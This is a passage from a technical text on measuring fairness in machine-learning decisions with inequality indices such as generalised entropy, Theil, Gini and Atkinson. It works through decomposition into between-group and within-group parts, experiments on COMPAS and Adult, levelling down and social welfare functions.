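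A weaker version, subgroup consistency, is harder to give up. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that under this property, overall inequality should rise if inequality rises in one group and does not fall in any other, while the groups' sizes and averages stay the same.

### Generalised entropy

Speicher and colleagues chose a family of indices with all of these properties, the generalised entropy indices. Write μ for the average benefit of n people, and r = b/μ for one person's benefit as a multiple of that average. The index with parameter α is

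$$GE_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{r_1^{\alpha}+r_2^{\alpha}+\cdots+r_n^{\alpha}}{n}-1\right).$$

Using multiples of the average makes the index scale invariant. If everyone receives the average benefit, every r is 1 and the index is zero. When α is above 1, raising the multiples to the power α increases the large multiples by more than it reduces the small ones, so the sum grows as benefits spread out.

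At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but it approaches a definite limit in both cases:

$$GE_0 = -\frac{\ln r_1+\ln r_2+\cdots+\ln r_n}{n}, \qquad GE_1 = \frac{r_1\ln r_1+r_2\ln r_2+\cdots+r_n\ln r_n}{n}.$$

GE₀ is the mean log deviation, and GE₁ is the Theil index. (The logarithms appear because (xᵅ − 1)/α approaches ln x as α approaches 0.) At α = 2 the formula reduces to

$$GE_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2,$$

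where σ is the standard deviation. The ratio σ/μ is the coefficient of variation, so GE₂ is half its square.

The parameter α determines which part of the distribution matters most. Suppose four people have benefits of 1, 2, 8 and 9. We can move half a unit from the person with 2 to the person with 1, or from the person with 9 to the person with 8. Either transfer makes two people equal, and the index falls by these amounts:

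| α | Transfer at the bottom (2 to 1) | Transfer at the top (9 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0294 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.0085 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0043 |

At α = 0 the transfer at the bottom has 34 times the effect of the one at the top, and negative values of α give even more weight to the bottom. At α = 2 the two transfers have the same effect, and above 2 the one at the top has more. *Fairboard* describes α = 2 as emphasising the upper tail. This is true compared with the Theil index, but the table shows that α = 2 gives equal transfers over equal distances the same weight at the top and the bottom.

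### Shorrocks's theorem

Other formulas also satisfy most of the properties. The main reason to use this family is a result in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* (Shorrocks, 1980). If an index is anonymous, zero only at equality, population invariant, scale invariant, differentiable and additively decomposable in the sense just given, then it must be a positive multiple of a generalised entropy index for some α.

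Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, sets out how the conditions lead there. Anonymity, zero at equality and decomposability already force the index into the form

$$I = \frac{1}{\theta(\mu,n)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(b_i)-f(\mu)\right],$$

where f is a strictly convex function (one that curves upwards) and θ depends only on the average and the number of people. Scale invariance then requires the whole expression to stay the same when every benefit doubles or triples. That condition gives a differential equation for f, whose solutions are a power of b, the logarithm of b, or b times its logarithm. The solutions may also contain a constant and a multiple of b, but these cancel in the sum because deviations from an average add up to zero. Population invariance makes θ proportional to n, and what remains is the generalised entropy formula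 with its two limits.

This result depends on decomposability. Speicher and colleagues omit that condition in their one-line summary of the theorem, where they describe generalised entropy as the only differentiable family that is population and scale invariant. Without the condition, the claim would be false, since the Atkinson index is also differentiable and has both properties.

*Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups* (Shorrocks, 1984) dropped the requirement of differentiability and weakened decomposability, requiring only that overall inequality can be calculated from the size, average and inequality of each group. The indices that qualify are increasing functions of additively decomposable ones, and they include the Atkinson index, which the 1980 theorem excluded. *A general class of additively decomposable inequality measures* (Foster and Shneyerov, 1999) found a wider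 family by letting other kinds of mean replace the ordinary average when separating the groups. Equal benefit compares ordinary averages, so the 1980 theorem is the relevant one here. It doesn't determine which α to use, and it gives no reason to reject other indices if one never intends to split the result by group.

### The ten people at α = 2

For the ten people and two classifiers, the average individual benefit is 1 under both C1 and C2, so the calculation is short. The squares of the benefits add up to 14 under C1 and 16 under C2:

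$$GE_2(C1)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{14}{10}-1\right)=0.2, \qquad GE_2(C2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{16}{10}-1\right)=0.3.$$

C2 is therefore more unequal, even though it gives every group the same average benefit and C1 does not. All of C2's inequality is within groups. It is safer to treat the two figures as a ranking than to say that C2 is 50 per cent more unfair, because, as Cowell remarks, people seldom give a formal argument for using an index rather than its square or its logarithm.

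These numbers can also be calculated more simply. A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, and a mistake gives a benefit one unit higher or lower. When wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally common, GE₂ is half the share of decisions that are wrong, so it adds no information beyond an ordinary error rate. That share is four in ten for C1 and six in ten for C2.

The index does add information when one kind of mistake is more common than the other. If a classifier wrongly refused four of the ten people and made no other mistakes, GE₂ would be 0.33. If it wrongly approved four people instead, GE₂ would be only 0.06. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, but wrong refusals lower the average benefit and wrong approvals raise it, and the index measures the spread relative to the average.

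### Gini, Hoover, Atkinson and the plain gap

The Gini coefficient is the average difference between all pairs of people, divided by twice the average benefit:

$$G=\frac{1}{2n^2\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|b_i-b_j|.$$

The Gini coefficient lies between 0 and 1, allows benefits of zero, and is familiar to many people from news about incomes. However, it fails subgroup consistency. Suppose a bank retrains its model, and the loans to one group's three members change from $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000 to $10,000, $70,000 and $70,000, while the two members of the other group still get $30,000 each. The first group's average stays at $50,000 and its Gini coefficient falls from 0.31 to 0.27, yet the Gini coefficient for all five people rises from 0.29 to 0.30. This is because the effect of a transfer depends on how many people rank between the giver and the receiver, who can include members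 of the other group. In the same example, GE₂ falls both within the first group and overall.

The Hoover index is the share of the total benefit that would have to change hands to make everyone equal:

$$H=\frac{1}{2n\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|b_i-\mu|.$$

This index is the easiest to explain, but it does not change when benefit is transferred between people on the same side of the average. The benefits (1, 3, 8) average 4. If the second person gives one unit to the first, the result is (2, 2, 8), and H stays at one third. The index therefore satisfies the transfer principle only in the weak sense that such a transfer never raises it.

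The Atkinson index has a parameter ε, the inequality aversion:

$$A_\varepsilon = 1-\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}} \quad (\varepsilon\neq 1), \qquad A_1=1-\frac{(b_1b_2\cdots b_n)^{1/n}}{\mu}.$$

The formula divides the equally distributed equivalent by μ. This equivalent is the benefit that, if everyone had it, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution. An index of 0.22 means that people could lose 22 per cent of the total benefit without any loss of social welfare, provided they shared the rest equally. As *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) notes, raising ε makes the index more sensitive to the lower end of the distribution, an adjustment that the ordinary Gini coefficient doesn't offer.

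For α below 1, the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − α ranks distributions exactly as generalised entropy does, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience. GE₂ has no equivalent Atkinson index because ε would have to be −1, and negative inequality aversion means a preference for inequality. Unlike generalised entropy, the Atkinson index does not split additively into within-group and between-group parts. *Fairness through Experimentation* lists decomposability among the index's advantages, but the index is decomposable only in the weaker sense of subgroup consistency.

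Finally, an auditor can skip all of these indices and report the plain gap, which is the highest group average minus the lowest. The gap doesn't reflect differences within groups or the groups' sizes. Speicher and colleagues show why size matters with an example of people who would default, 70 per cent of whom belong to one group and 30 per cent to another. They count a correct refusal as 1 and a wrong approval as 0. If a classifier wrongly approves 80 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller one, the group averages are 0.2 and 0.4. Swapping the two rates leaves the gap at 0.2. But if we give everyone their group's average, GE₂ is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second, because more people get the higher benefit under the second.

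Taking account of group size can also work against a small minority. Suppose one group averages 1 and a disadvantaged group averages 0.5. GE₂ between the groups is 0.056 if the disadvantaged group is half the population, but only 0.001 if it is one per cent. The difference in averages is 0.5 in both cases, and is probably more relevant to a member of the minority.

For the ten people, the indices come out as follows:

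| Index | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theil (α = 1) | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Generalised entropy, α = 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gini | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Hoover | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Plain gap between group averages | 0.50 | 0 |

### When indices disagree

Every index in the table except the plain gap ranks C2 as more unequal than C1. Under C1, two people have a benefit of 0, six have 1 and two have 2. If one of the six gives a unit to another of the six, three people have 0, four have 1 and three have 2, which is the distribution under C2. Apart from who gets what, C2 therefore differs from C1 by a single transfer that increases inequality, so any index that satisfies the transfer principle must be higher for C2.

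The Lorenz curve is the general tool for spotting such cases. It ranks people from the smallest benefit to the largest and plots the share of the total benefit held by the bottom x% of them, for every x from 0 to 100. With perfect equality the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the benefits, the further it sags below that diagonal. If one distribution's curve lies above another's and the averages are equal, every index that satisfies the transfer principle ranks the two distributions the same way. This is because a series of transfers from richer to poorer people always leads from the lower curve to the higher one, a result that Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2009), in *Fair welfare maximization*, trace to work by Kolm and Atkinson around 1970.

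If the curves cross, the choice of index decides the outcome. Suppose two lending rules each divide $120,000 among three applicants:

| | Loans | GE₀ | GE₂ | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | $10,000, $50,000, $60,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Rule 2 | $20,000, $20,000, $80,000 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The smallest loan is larger under rule 2, but the two smallest loans together are larger under rule 1. Rule 1 is more unequal by GE₀, which gives most weight to the smallest loans, while rule 2 is more unequal by GE₂ and the Gini coefficient. Choosing between these indices requires a judgment about how much it matters that the worst-off applicant gets $10,000 rather than $20,000, which further mathematics cannot settle.

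Indices can disagree in this way only when there are at least three people. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that with two people, any index that satisfies scale invariance and the transfer principle is an increasing function of the ratio of the larger amount to the smaller.

The choice of index often makes little difference for simple classifiers. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, every anonymous, population-invariant index depends only on the overall approval rate. For example, approving 50 of 100 applicants gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5 whichever 50 they are. If two classifiers have the same average individual benefit, as C1 and C2 do, the one with more mistakes is more unequal by every index that satisfies the transfer principle. The choice matters most when benefits take many values, such as loan amounts or days in jail, or when the averages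 differ.

Indices that look different can also carry the same information. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) includes Jain's fairness index, which comes from communications engineering, alongside the Gini and Theil indices. Jain's index equals 1/(1 + 2GE₂), so reporting both it and GE₂ adds no information.

### Zeros, negative values and added constants

Anyone whom C1 or C2 wrongly refuses has a benefit of 0. A single zero makes GE₀ infinite, because of its logarithm, and does the same to any generalised entropy index with a negative α. It also makes any Atkinson index with ε of 1 or more equal 1, its maximum. These indices therefore can't distinguish C1 from C2. The Gini and Hoover indices, generalised entropy indices with α above 0, and Atkinson indices with ε below 1 still work when some benefits are 0. The Theil index does too, because x ln x approaches 0 as x does.

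Changing the formula to handle zeros is risky. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025), a thesis on electricity pricing, leaves zeros out of the logarithms in the Atkinson index at ε = 1. If we do this for the ten people and still divide by everyone's average benefit, the index is −0.19 for C1 and −0.35 for C2. Both values are negative, and C2 now looks less unequal because the formula leaves out more of the people C2 wrongly refused. If we instead add a tiny amount to every benefit, the result depends on the amount. For C1, GE₀ is 0.79 if we add 0.01 and 1.70 if we add 0.0001.

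Negative benefits cause a different problem. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) notes that the permitted range of the generalised entropy parameter depends on which values can occur, and a negative number has no real square root or logarithm. GE₂ can still be calculated, but the result is often useless. In the lending example, the credit scores of the 200 Blues and Greens change by an average of 9.375 points, and the GE₂ of these changes is 27.5. It is that large mainly because gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving a small average, and it would grow without limit as the average approached zero. Speicher and colleagues therefore require all benefits to be non-negative and at least one to be positive.

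The obvious remedy is to add a positive constant to everyone's benefit, as the individual benefit does, but this also lowers any scale-invariant index. For example, defining the individual benefit as D − Y + 2 instead of D − Y + 1 lowers GE₂ for C1 from 0.2 to 0.05 without changing any decision.

Changing the constant can even reverse a ranking. A third classifier that wrongly refuses three of the ten people and makes no other mistakes is slightly more unequal than C1 with the original constant (GE₂ = 0.21), but less unequal than C1 with a constant of 2 (GE₂ = 0.036). An auditor who uses the individual benefit should choose the constant before seeing any results and check whether a different constant changes the ranking. Measuring a quantity with a natural zero, such as the amount of a loan, is better still.

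### Which index for which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable index |
|---|---|
| Finding out how much inequality lies between groups | Generalised entropy; α = 2 is simple to calculate and allows zeros |
| Giving most weight to the worst-off | GE₀, or Atkinson with ε of 1 or more, if every benefit is positive; otherwise α between 0 and 1, or Atkinson with ε below 1 |
| Explaining a result to the public | Hoover, or Gini if nobody will split it by group |
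| Protecting a small minority | The plain gap between group averages, alongside any index |
| Benefits that can be negative or have an arbitrary zero | The plain gap, the variance or another translation-invariant measure, always stating the units |

It can also help to report two indices, one sensitive to the bottom of the distribution and one to the top. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) do this for online platforms in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, where the benefit is something like the credibility that a ranking system gives each user. They treat the indices as complementary because unfairness can involve excluding people at the bottom or concentrating benefit at the top. If both indices favour the same algorithm, an auditor can report that result with more confidence. If they favour different algorithms, the auditor should show the benefits themselves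 and say who gains and who loses.

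## Splitting inequality into parts between and within groups

GE₂ is 0.2 for C1 and 0.3 for C2, but these totals don't show how much of the inequality is between groups. Generalised entropy is decomposable, so an auditor can split each total into a part between groups and a part within them.

### The formula and its weights

Suppose group g makes up a share p_g of the population. Let μ_g be its average benefit, r_g = μ_g/μ that average relative to the overall one, and GE_α(g) the inequality among its own members. For any α other than 0 and 1,

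$$GE_\alpha = \underbrace{\sum_{g} p_g\, r_g^{\alpha}\, GE_\alpha(g)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{g} p_g\, r_g^{\alpha} - 1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

The split works because a person's benefit relative to the overall average is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{b}{\mu}=\frac{b}{\mu_g}\times\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}.$$

The first ratio depends on the person's position in the group, and the second depends on the group's position in the population. Raising both to the power α and averaging over each group gives the two parts.

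The weight on each group's internal inequality is the group's share of the population times the ratio of its average benefit to the overall average, raised to the power α. At α = 0 the weight is the group's share of the population, and at α = 1 it is the group's share of the total benefit. At α = 2 the ratio is squared, so inequality inside a well-treated group counts more than the same inequality inside a badly treated group of the same size.

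As Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, the weights add up to 1 only at α = 0 and α = 1. At α = 2 they add up to 1 plus twice the between-group part. A change in one group's average also changes the weights in the within-group part, so the two parts are not fully independent. The weights are independent of the group averages only at α = 0, but GE₀ is infinite if anyone has a benefit of zero.

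There is a simpler way to do the calculation at α = 2. Write σ_g for the standard deviation of benefits in group g. Then

$$GE_2=\frac{1}{2\mu^2}\left[\sum_g p_g\,\sigma_g^2+\sum_g p_g\,(\mu_g-\mu)^2\right].$$

This is the usual split of variance into within-group and between-group parts, divided by twice the square of the average. The weights are now just each group's share of the population.

### Splitting the ten-person example

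For the ten people, the formula with α = 2 gives the following:

| | Group | Average benefit | Inequality inside the group | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| | 2 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.625 | 0.1375 |
| | 3 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.225 | 0.0375 |
| C2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Under C1, groups 2 and 3 each contain 40 per cent of the people, and their averages each differ from the overall average of 1 by 0.25. The between-group part is therefore ½(0.4 × 0.25² + 0.4 × 0.25²) = 0.025. Under C2, every group averages 1, so the between-group part is zero.

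| | Between groups | Within groups | Total | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 | 6 of 10 |
| C2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 of 10 |

Even under C1, which fails equal benefit, only an eighth of the inequality is between groups.

The original paper gives different group averages for C1 (1, 0.75 and 1.25). Speicher and colleagues appear to have reversed the sign in their illustration, subtracting the prediction from the label. The reversal doesn't change either part of the index in this example, but it makes group 2 look like the worst-treated group when it is the best-treated.

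### Why opposite mistakes cancel

C2 makes six mistakes, and none of them shows up in the group averages. With the individual benefit, a group's average differs from 1 by

$$\mu_g-1=\text{share wrongly approved}-\text{share wrongly refused},$$

where both are shares of the whole group. (This is the gap between approval rate and base rate, written in terms of mistakes.) Under C2, both shares are a half in group 1 and a quarter in groups 2 and 3.

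Jin and colleagues say an algorithm gives equal benefit when this difference is the same in every group. They contrast this with "equal error", which requires the sum of the two shares to be the same. C2 fails equal error because all of its decisions about group 1 are wrong, while only half of its decisions about the other groups are. An algorithm meets both conditions only if each kind of mistake affects the same share of every group.

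An auditor who compares only the groups' average benefits may be unable to tell random decisions from perfect ones. Suppose a bank ignores its applicants' records and approves people at random, setting each group's approval rate equal to its base rate. Every group then has an average benefit of 1, as it would under a perfect predictor. If all the base rates are 50 per cent, half the bank's decisions are wrong and GE₂ is 0.25, all of it within groups.

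The two errors cancel exactly only because the formula scores a wrong approval as far above 1 as it scores a wrong refusal below 1. The cancellation is also purely arithmetical, since person 1 deserves the loan that C2 refuses and gains nothing from person 2's undeserved approval.

### Group size and the choice between benefits and losses

The previous section used an example from Speicher and colleagues to show that group sizes affect the between-group part. Everyone in it would default, 70 per cent of the people belong to a larger group, and the rest belong to a smaller one. Counting a correct refusal as a benefit of 1 made one classifier more unequal than its mirror image. But an auditor could just as reasonably treat a wrong approval as a loss of 1 and measure how unequally the losses fall:

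| Wrongly approved in the larger group | Wrongly approved in the smaller group | Between-group GE₂ of benefits | Between-group GE₂ of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.062 | 0.008 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.036 | 0.010 |

The two columns rank the rows in opposite orders, although they describe the same decisions. In all four cases, the variance between the group averages is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084. The index divides this by twice the square of the overall average, and only that average changes. The average benefit is 0.26 in the first row and 0.34 in the second, while the average loss is 0.74 in the first and 0.66 in the second.

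Group size affects the index here only through the overall average, and whether a higher average raises or lowers the index depends on whether the auditor counts benefits or losses. The classifier that makes more mistakes has a smaller total benefit and a larger total loss, so the same gap is larger relative to benefit and smaller relative to loss. An auditor comparing classifiers this way should choose what to count in advance and also report the gap itself, which is 20 percentage points in every case.

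### Closing the gap can raise the total

Replacing C1 with C2 removes 0.025 of inequality between groups and adds 0.125 within them. More generally, suppose a bank considers only models that meet some standard of accuracy. Let F be the model with the lowest total inequality and G the one with the lowest between-group inequality. If several models tie for the lowest total, let F be the one among them with the lowest between-group inequality. Speicher and colleagues prove that if G has less between-group inequality than F, it must have enough additional within-group inequality to make its total higher than F's.

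F has the lowest possible total inequality and, among models with that total, the smallest between-group part. G's between-group part is smaller than F's, so G's total must be higher. G's within-group part must therefore exceed F's by more than G's total exceeds F's.

This result is weaker than it may seem because it compares G with the model that has the lowest total inequality, which banks rarely use. G could be better in both respects than an ordinary model trained for accuracy.

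The effect on total inequality depends on how the bank closes the gap between groups. Starting from C1, the bank could refuse person 5, who would default, and approve person 10, who would repay. Every group would then average 1, and total inequality would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 because the bank would have corrected two mistakes. If it instead refused person 5 and approved person 8, who would default, it would correct one mistake and make another. Every group would again average 1, but total inequality would stay at 0.2, all of it now within groups.

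*IF-City* (2022), which applies generalised entropy to city planning, notes that planners can reduce inequality among residents by lowering the average benefit of well-off groups, raising that of badly-off groups, or narrowing the spread inside each group. A planner can therefore improve the index by making a well-off group worse off, so some measure of the level of benefit is needed as well.

### Finer groups have a larger between-group share

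The size of the between-group part also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. Suppose the three people whom C2 wrongly refuses (persons 1, 4 and 7) are women and the other seven are men. Total inequality is still 0.3, and comparing the three original groups still shows no inequality between them. But comparing women with men gives a between-group part of 0.21, and comparing all six combinations of group and gender gives 0.23.

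Splitting groups further can never reduce the between-group part of inequality. When an auditor divides a group in two, the inequality inside it splits into a part between the new subgroups and a part within them. The part between subgroups is zero or positive and now counts as between-group inequality, while the total stays the same. If the auditor continues until each person is a separate group, the between-group part equals the total inequality among individuals.

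So a small between-group share may only mean that the categories are coarse. In the example, a bank that reported C2's results by race alone would appear perfectly fair while refusing every woman who deserved a loan. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. Very fine groups can make a fair algorithm look unfair, because the averages of tiny groups differ by chance.

### Experiments on the two parts

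Speicher and colleagues tested these ideas in 2018 on two standard data sets. COMPAS covered 5,786 criminal defendants, and the models used five features to predict whether each would reoffend within two years. Adult covered 44,434 people, and the models used eleven features to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The groups were combinations of gender and race. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data, with 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. They measured individual benefit with α = 2.

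At any given cutoff, the between-group part was a very small fraction of the total. For logistic regression on COMPAS, it never exceeded about 0.01. The total reached nearly 0.6, but only when the model refused almost everyone. At their ordinary cutoffs, the three models had totals between 0.134 and 0.151. The between-group share grew as the researchers added age and formed finer groups, as the theory requires.

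Even so, the random forest had a noticeably smaller between-group share than the other two models for some groupings, although all three had an accuracy of 65 to 67 per cent. An organisation may therefore be able to reduce the gap between groups by choosing among similarly accurate models.

In the best-known experiment, Speicher and colleagues applied a training method by Zafar and colleagues to the COMPAS data set to equalise false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. The method limits how strongly race is related to how far misclassified people fall from the model's decision boundary. The researchers tested 21 settings of this limit, from no constraint to the strictest possible one. As inequality between the groups fell, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality rose over part of the range, and in some settings it was higher than without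 any constraint. Reducing inequality between groups can therefore increase total inequality, though this experiment tested only one method on one data set.

A larger test showed the same pattern, though the effects were mostly small. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures*, compared their own training method with several others that impose fairness constraints. They used Adult and a US data set on public health insurance, with the same benefit function and α = 2, and repeated each experiment 100 times. In every setting, every constrained method increased within-group inequality compared with an ordinary support vector machine. The increases were all under half of one per cent on the insurance data, but on Adult, a method that enforces equalised odds between men and women raised within-group inequality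 by about 8 per cent.

Dentcheva and Tian's own method lowered within-group inequality by 3 to 6 per cent on Adult and by 10 to 11 per cent on the insurance data. It penalises differences in risk between groups during training without forcing error rates to match. On Adult it also classified people slightly more accurately than the alternatives, which would by itself reduce within-group inequality. These results suggest that gaps between groups can be closed without treating individuals more unevenly, though rigid constraints often make treatment slightly more uneven.

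Jin and colleagues tested whether limiting total inequality also closes the gap between groups. Their algorithm minimizes errors while keeping the index below a chosen cap. They tried it on Adult, with men and women as the groups, and on COMPAS, with white and Black defendants. As they loosened the cap, the between-group part rose on one data set and fell on the other, and the gaps in false negative and false positive rates also moved in opposite directions. Limiting total inequality is therefore an unreliable way to achieve equal benefit. However, the algorithm could only mix different cutoffs on the scores of a single logistic regression, with each cutoff applied to everyone alike, which left it little room to do better.

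Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*. They counted likes and retweets for 174,600 Twitter users on each day of 2021 and compared daily inequality among all users with the average difference between demographic groups. The two tended to rise and fall together, with rank correlations of up to 0.61 for groups defined by one characteristic and 0.78 for groups defined by two.

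Inequality among individuals might therefore serve as a rough warning sign when a company doesn't know its users' race or gender. But part of the correlation may come from the measure of group differences, which uses absolute numbers of likes and retweets and so tends to be larger on busy days. A measure based on the ratio of the lowest group average to the highest had weaker correlations. The study also observed days on which inequality happened to be lower, and did not test what happens when a platform deliberately reduces it.

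Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which inequality between groups and overall inequality can each change without the other. Six people in two groups share a resource unequally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Swapping the amounts held by two people from different groups makes the group averages equal but leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. Moving some of the resource between members of the same group lowers the coefficient to 0.21 without changing the group averages.

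Large inequality within groups also appears in recommender systems. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to recommend films, jobs and music, and measured how well the recommendations matched what each user later chose. For the best film recommender, the Gini coefficient was 0.13 between the averages of 12 groups and 0.71 between individuals. Inequality within groups was almost as high as total inequality however they grouped the users. Much of this inequality may be due to luck. About 62 per cent of users received no film that matched their later choices, but each list had only ten recommendations, so a user with no matches in one list could do well in the next.

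### How much the between-group part should count

In most of these experiments, the between-group part is very small, mainly because the calculation squares deviations from the average. Suppose two equally large groups have average benefits of 0.95 and 1.05, and a third of all decisions are wrong. For every 100 people in each group, the favoured group then gets ten more approvals relative to what its members deserve. Few people would call that gap trivial, but it contributes only 0.00125 to a total of about 0.167, or less than one per cent. Each wrong decision moves someone a whole unit from the overall average of 1, while each group's average is only 0.05 away from it, and squaring widens that difference.

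The between-group part of inequality can grow as people face more decisions. Suppose everyone in the example faces 100 such decisions over a lifetime and the mistakes are independent of each other. Individual bad luck largely averages out, while the gap between the groups stays the same. The between-group part therefore grows to about 43 per cent of the total inequality in people's average benefit over all 100 decisions. If the mistakes are not independent, for example because every lender uses the same model, the same individuals lose every time and within-group inequality lasts too.

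The law gives another reason to focus on groups. A lender that wrongly refuses applicants at random is bad at its job, but one that wrongly refuses mainly Black applicants may also be breaking the law. Speicher and colleagues accept that a focus on the between-group part may be justified for legal reasons or to redress particular social prejudices. If a group has suffered from past discrimination, a new algorithm that benefits it less than other groups makes its disadvantage worse. Inequality within groups doesn't add to past discrimination in this way, unless the people who lose out belong to a smaller group that the auditor has overlooked.

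Lenders also have reasons to reduce many of the mistakes that cause within-group inequality, because they lose money on defaults and lose good customers when they wrongly refuse loans. They have much less reason to care whether those mistakes affect some groups more than others.

A narrow focus on groups can miss unfair treatment of individuals. Someone who wrongly spends months in jail is no better off because the court wrongly released another member of the same group. Closing a gap between groups can also mean treating similar people differently. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that if a court uses a different cutoff for each group, defendants with the same score may receive different decisions. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about strict group parity in general.

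Within-group inequality is a poor measure of that problem, though. Suppose ten applicants have identical records, and seven of them would repay. A bank that approves all ten treats them alike, but the seven have a benefit of 1 and the other three a benefit of 2, so GE₂ is 0.06. No bank could know in advance which three would default. Some within-group inequality comes from the limits of prediction, so an auditor shouldn't treat all of it as unfairness the bank could have avoided.

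*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* suggests that whoever uses the algorithm may choose which part to prioritise. That seems to give too much freedom to a lender or court, which could choose whichever part made it look better. For decisions covered by discrimination law, the group averages deserve priority, and the auditor should judge the gap between them in units of benefit, because its share of total inequality is almost certain to be small. Within-group inequality is most useful for checking how an organisation closed the gap. If a bank replaced C1 with C2, group 1's average would stay at 1, but both members of that group would get wrong decisions instead of correct ones.

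## Taking the level of benefit into account

A bank that chose between models by inequality alone could leave most of its applicants worse off. Among Heidari and colleagues' four models, it would choose A, which gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, over D, which gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Pareto dominance, which requires that nobody be worse off, can't rank the two models, because one person gets slightly less under D and the other four get more.

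The philosophical version of this complaint is the levelling-down objection that equality can't be all that matters, because one can always reach it by making some people worse off and nobody better off. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes strict egalitarianism as the view that everyone should have the same level of goods. A strict egalitarian must reject an unequal distribution even if it would make everyone better off.

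### Levelling down in practice

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can start by moving some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", beginning with those the model is least certain about. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, moving more Black patients would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap may remain. The developers could then close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but that would help no Black patients and would leave more white patients with undiagnosed cancer.

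This can happen without anyone intending it. Fairness software usually looks for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity criterion, and changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly. Both groups contain such predictions. Raising the worse-off group to the level of the better-off group would also require changing higher-confidence predictions, so raising one group a little and lowering the other loses less accuracy.

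Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult income data. They enforced three parity criteria in turn, and each time the relevant rate rose for one sex and fell for the other. One group gained, so the result alone doesn't prove that the other group's loss was unnecessary. But in a further test, they raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without changing the men's rate. Levelling up in this way typically reduces accuracy more than moving the two rates toward each other.

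Some losses are unavoidable when resources are scarce, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes these from levelling down. If a clinic can scan only 100 patients, it can't scan more Black patients without scanning fewer white ones, so the white patients' loss allows someone else to benefit.

### A family of welfare functions

A social welfare function takes account of both the level of benefit and its spread. Heidari and colleagues set out the axioms from which economists derive the standard family:

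- If everyone is better off, welfare is higher.
- It doesn't matter who gets which benefit.
- When we compare two distributions, people who get the same benefit in both make no difference to the result.
- Multiplying every benefit by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

If the ranking is also continuous, so that tiny changes in benefit never make it jump, it must come from a formula of this kind:

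$$W_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\quad(\varepsilon\neq 1),\qquad W_1=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln b_i.$$

The transfer principle then requires the inequality aversion ε to be above 0.

Inequality indices violate the first and third axioms. Suppose three people each have a benefit of 1, and one person's benefit rises to 2. GE₂ increases from 0 to 0.06, although nobody has lost anything. If one of the other two had a benefit of 10 instead of 1, the same improvement would lower GE₂ from 0.56 to 0.43. A welfare function from this family rises by the same amount in both cases.

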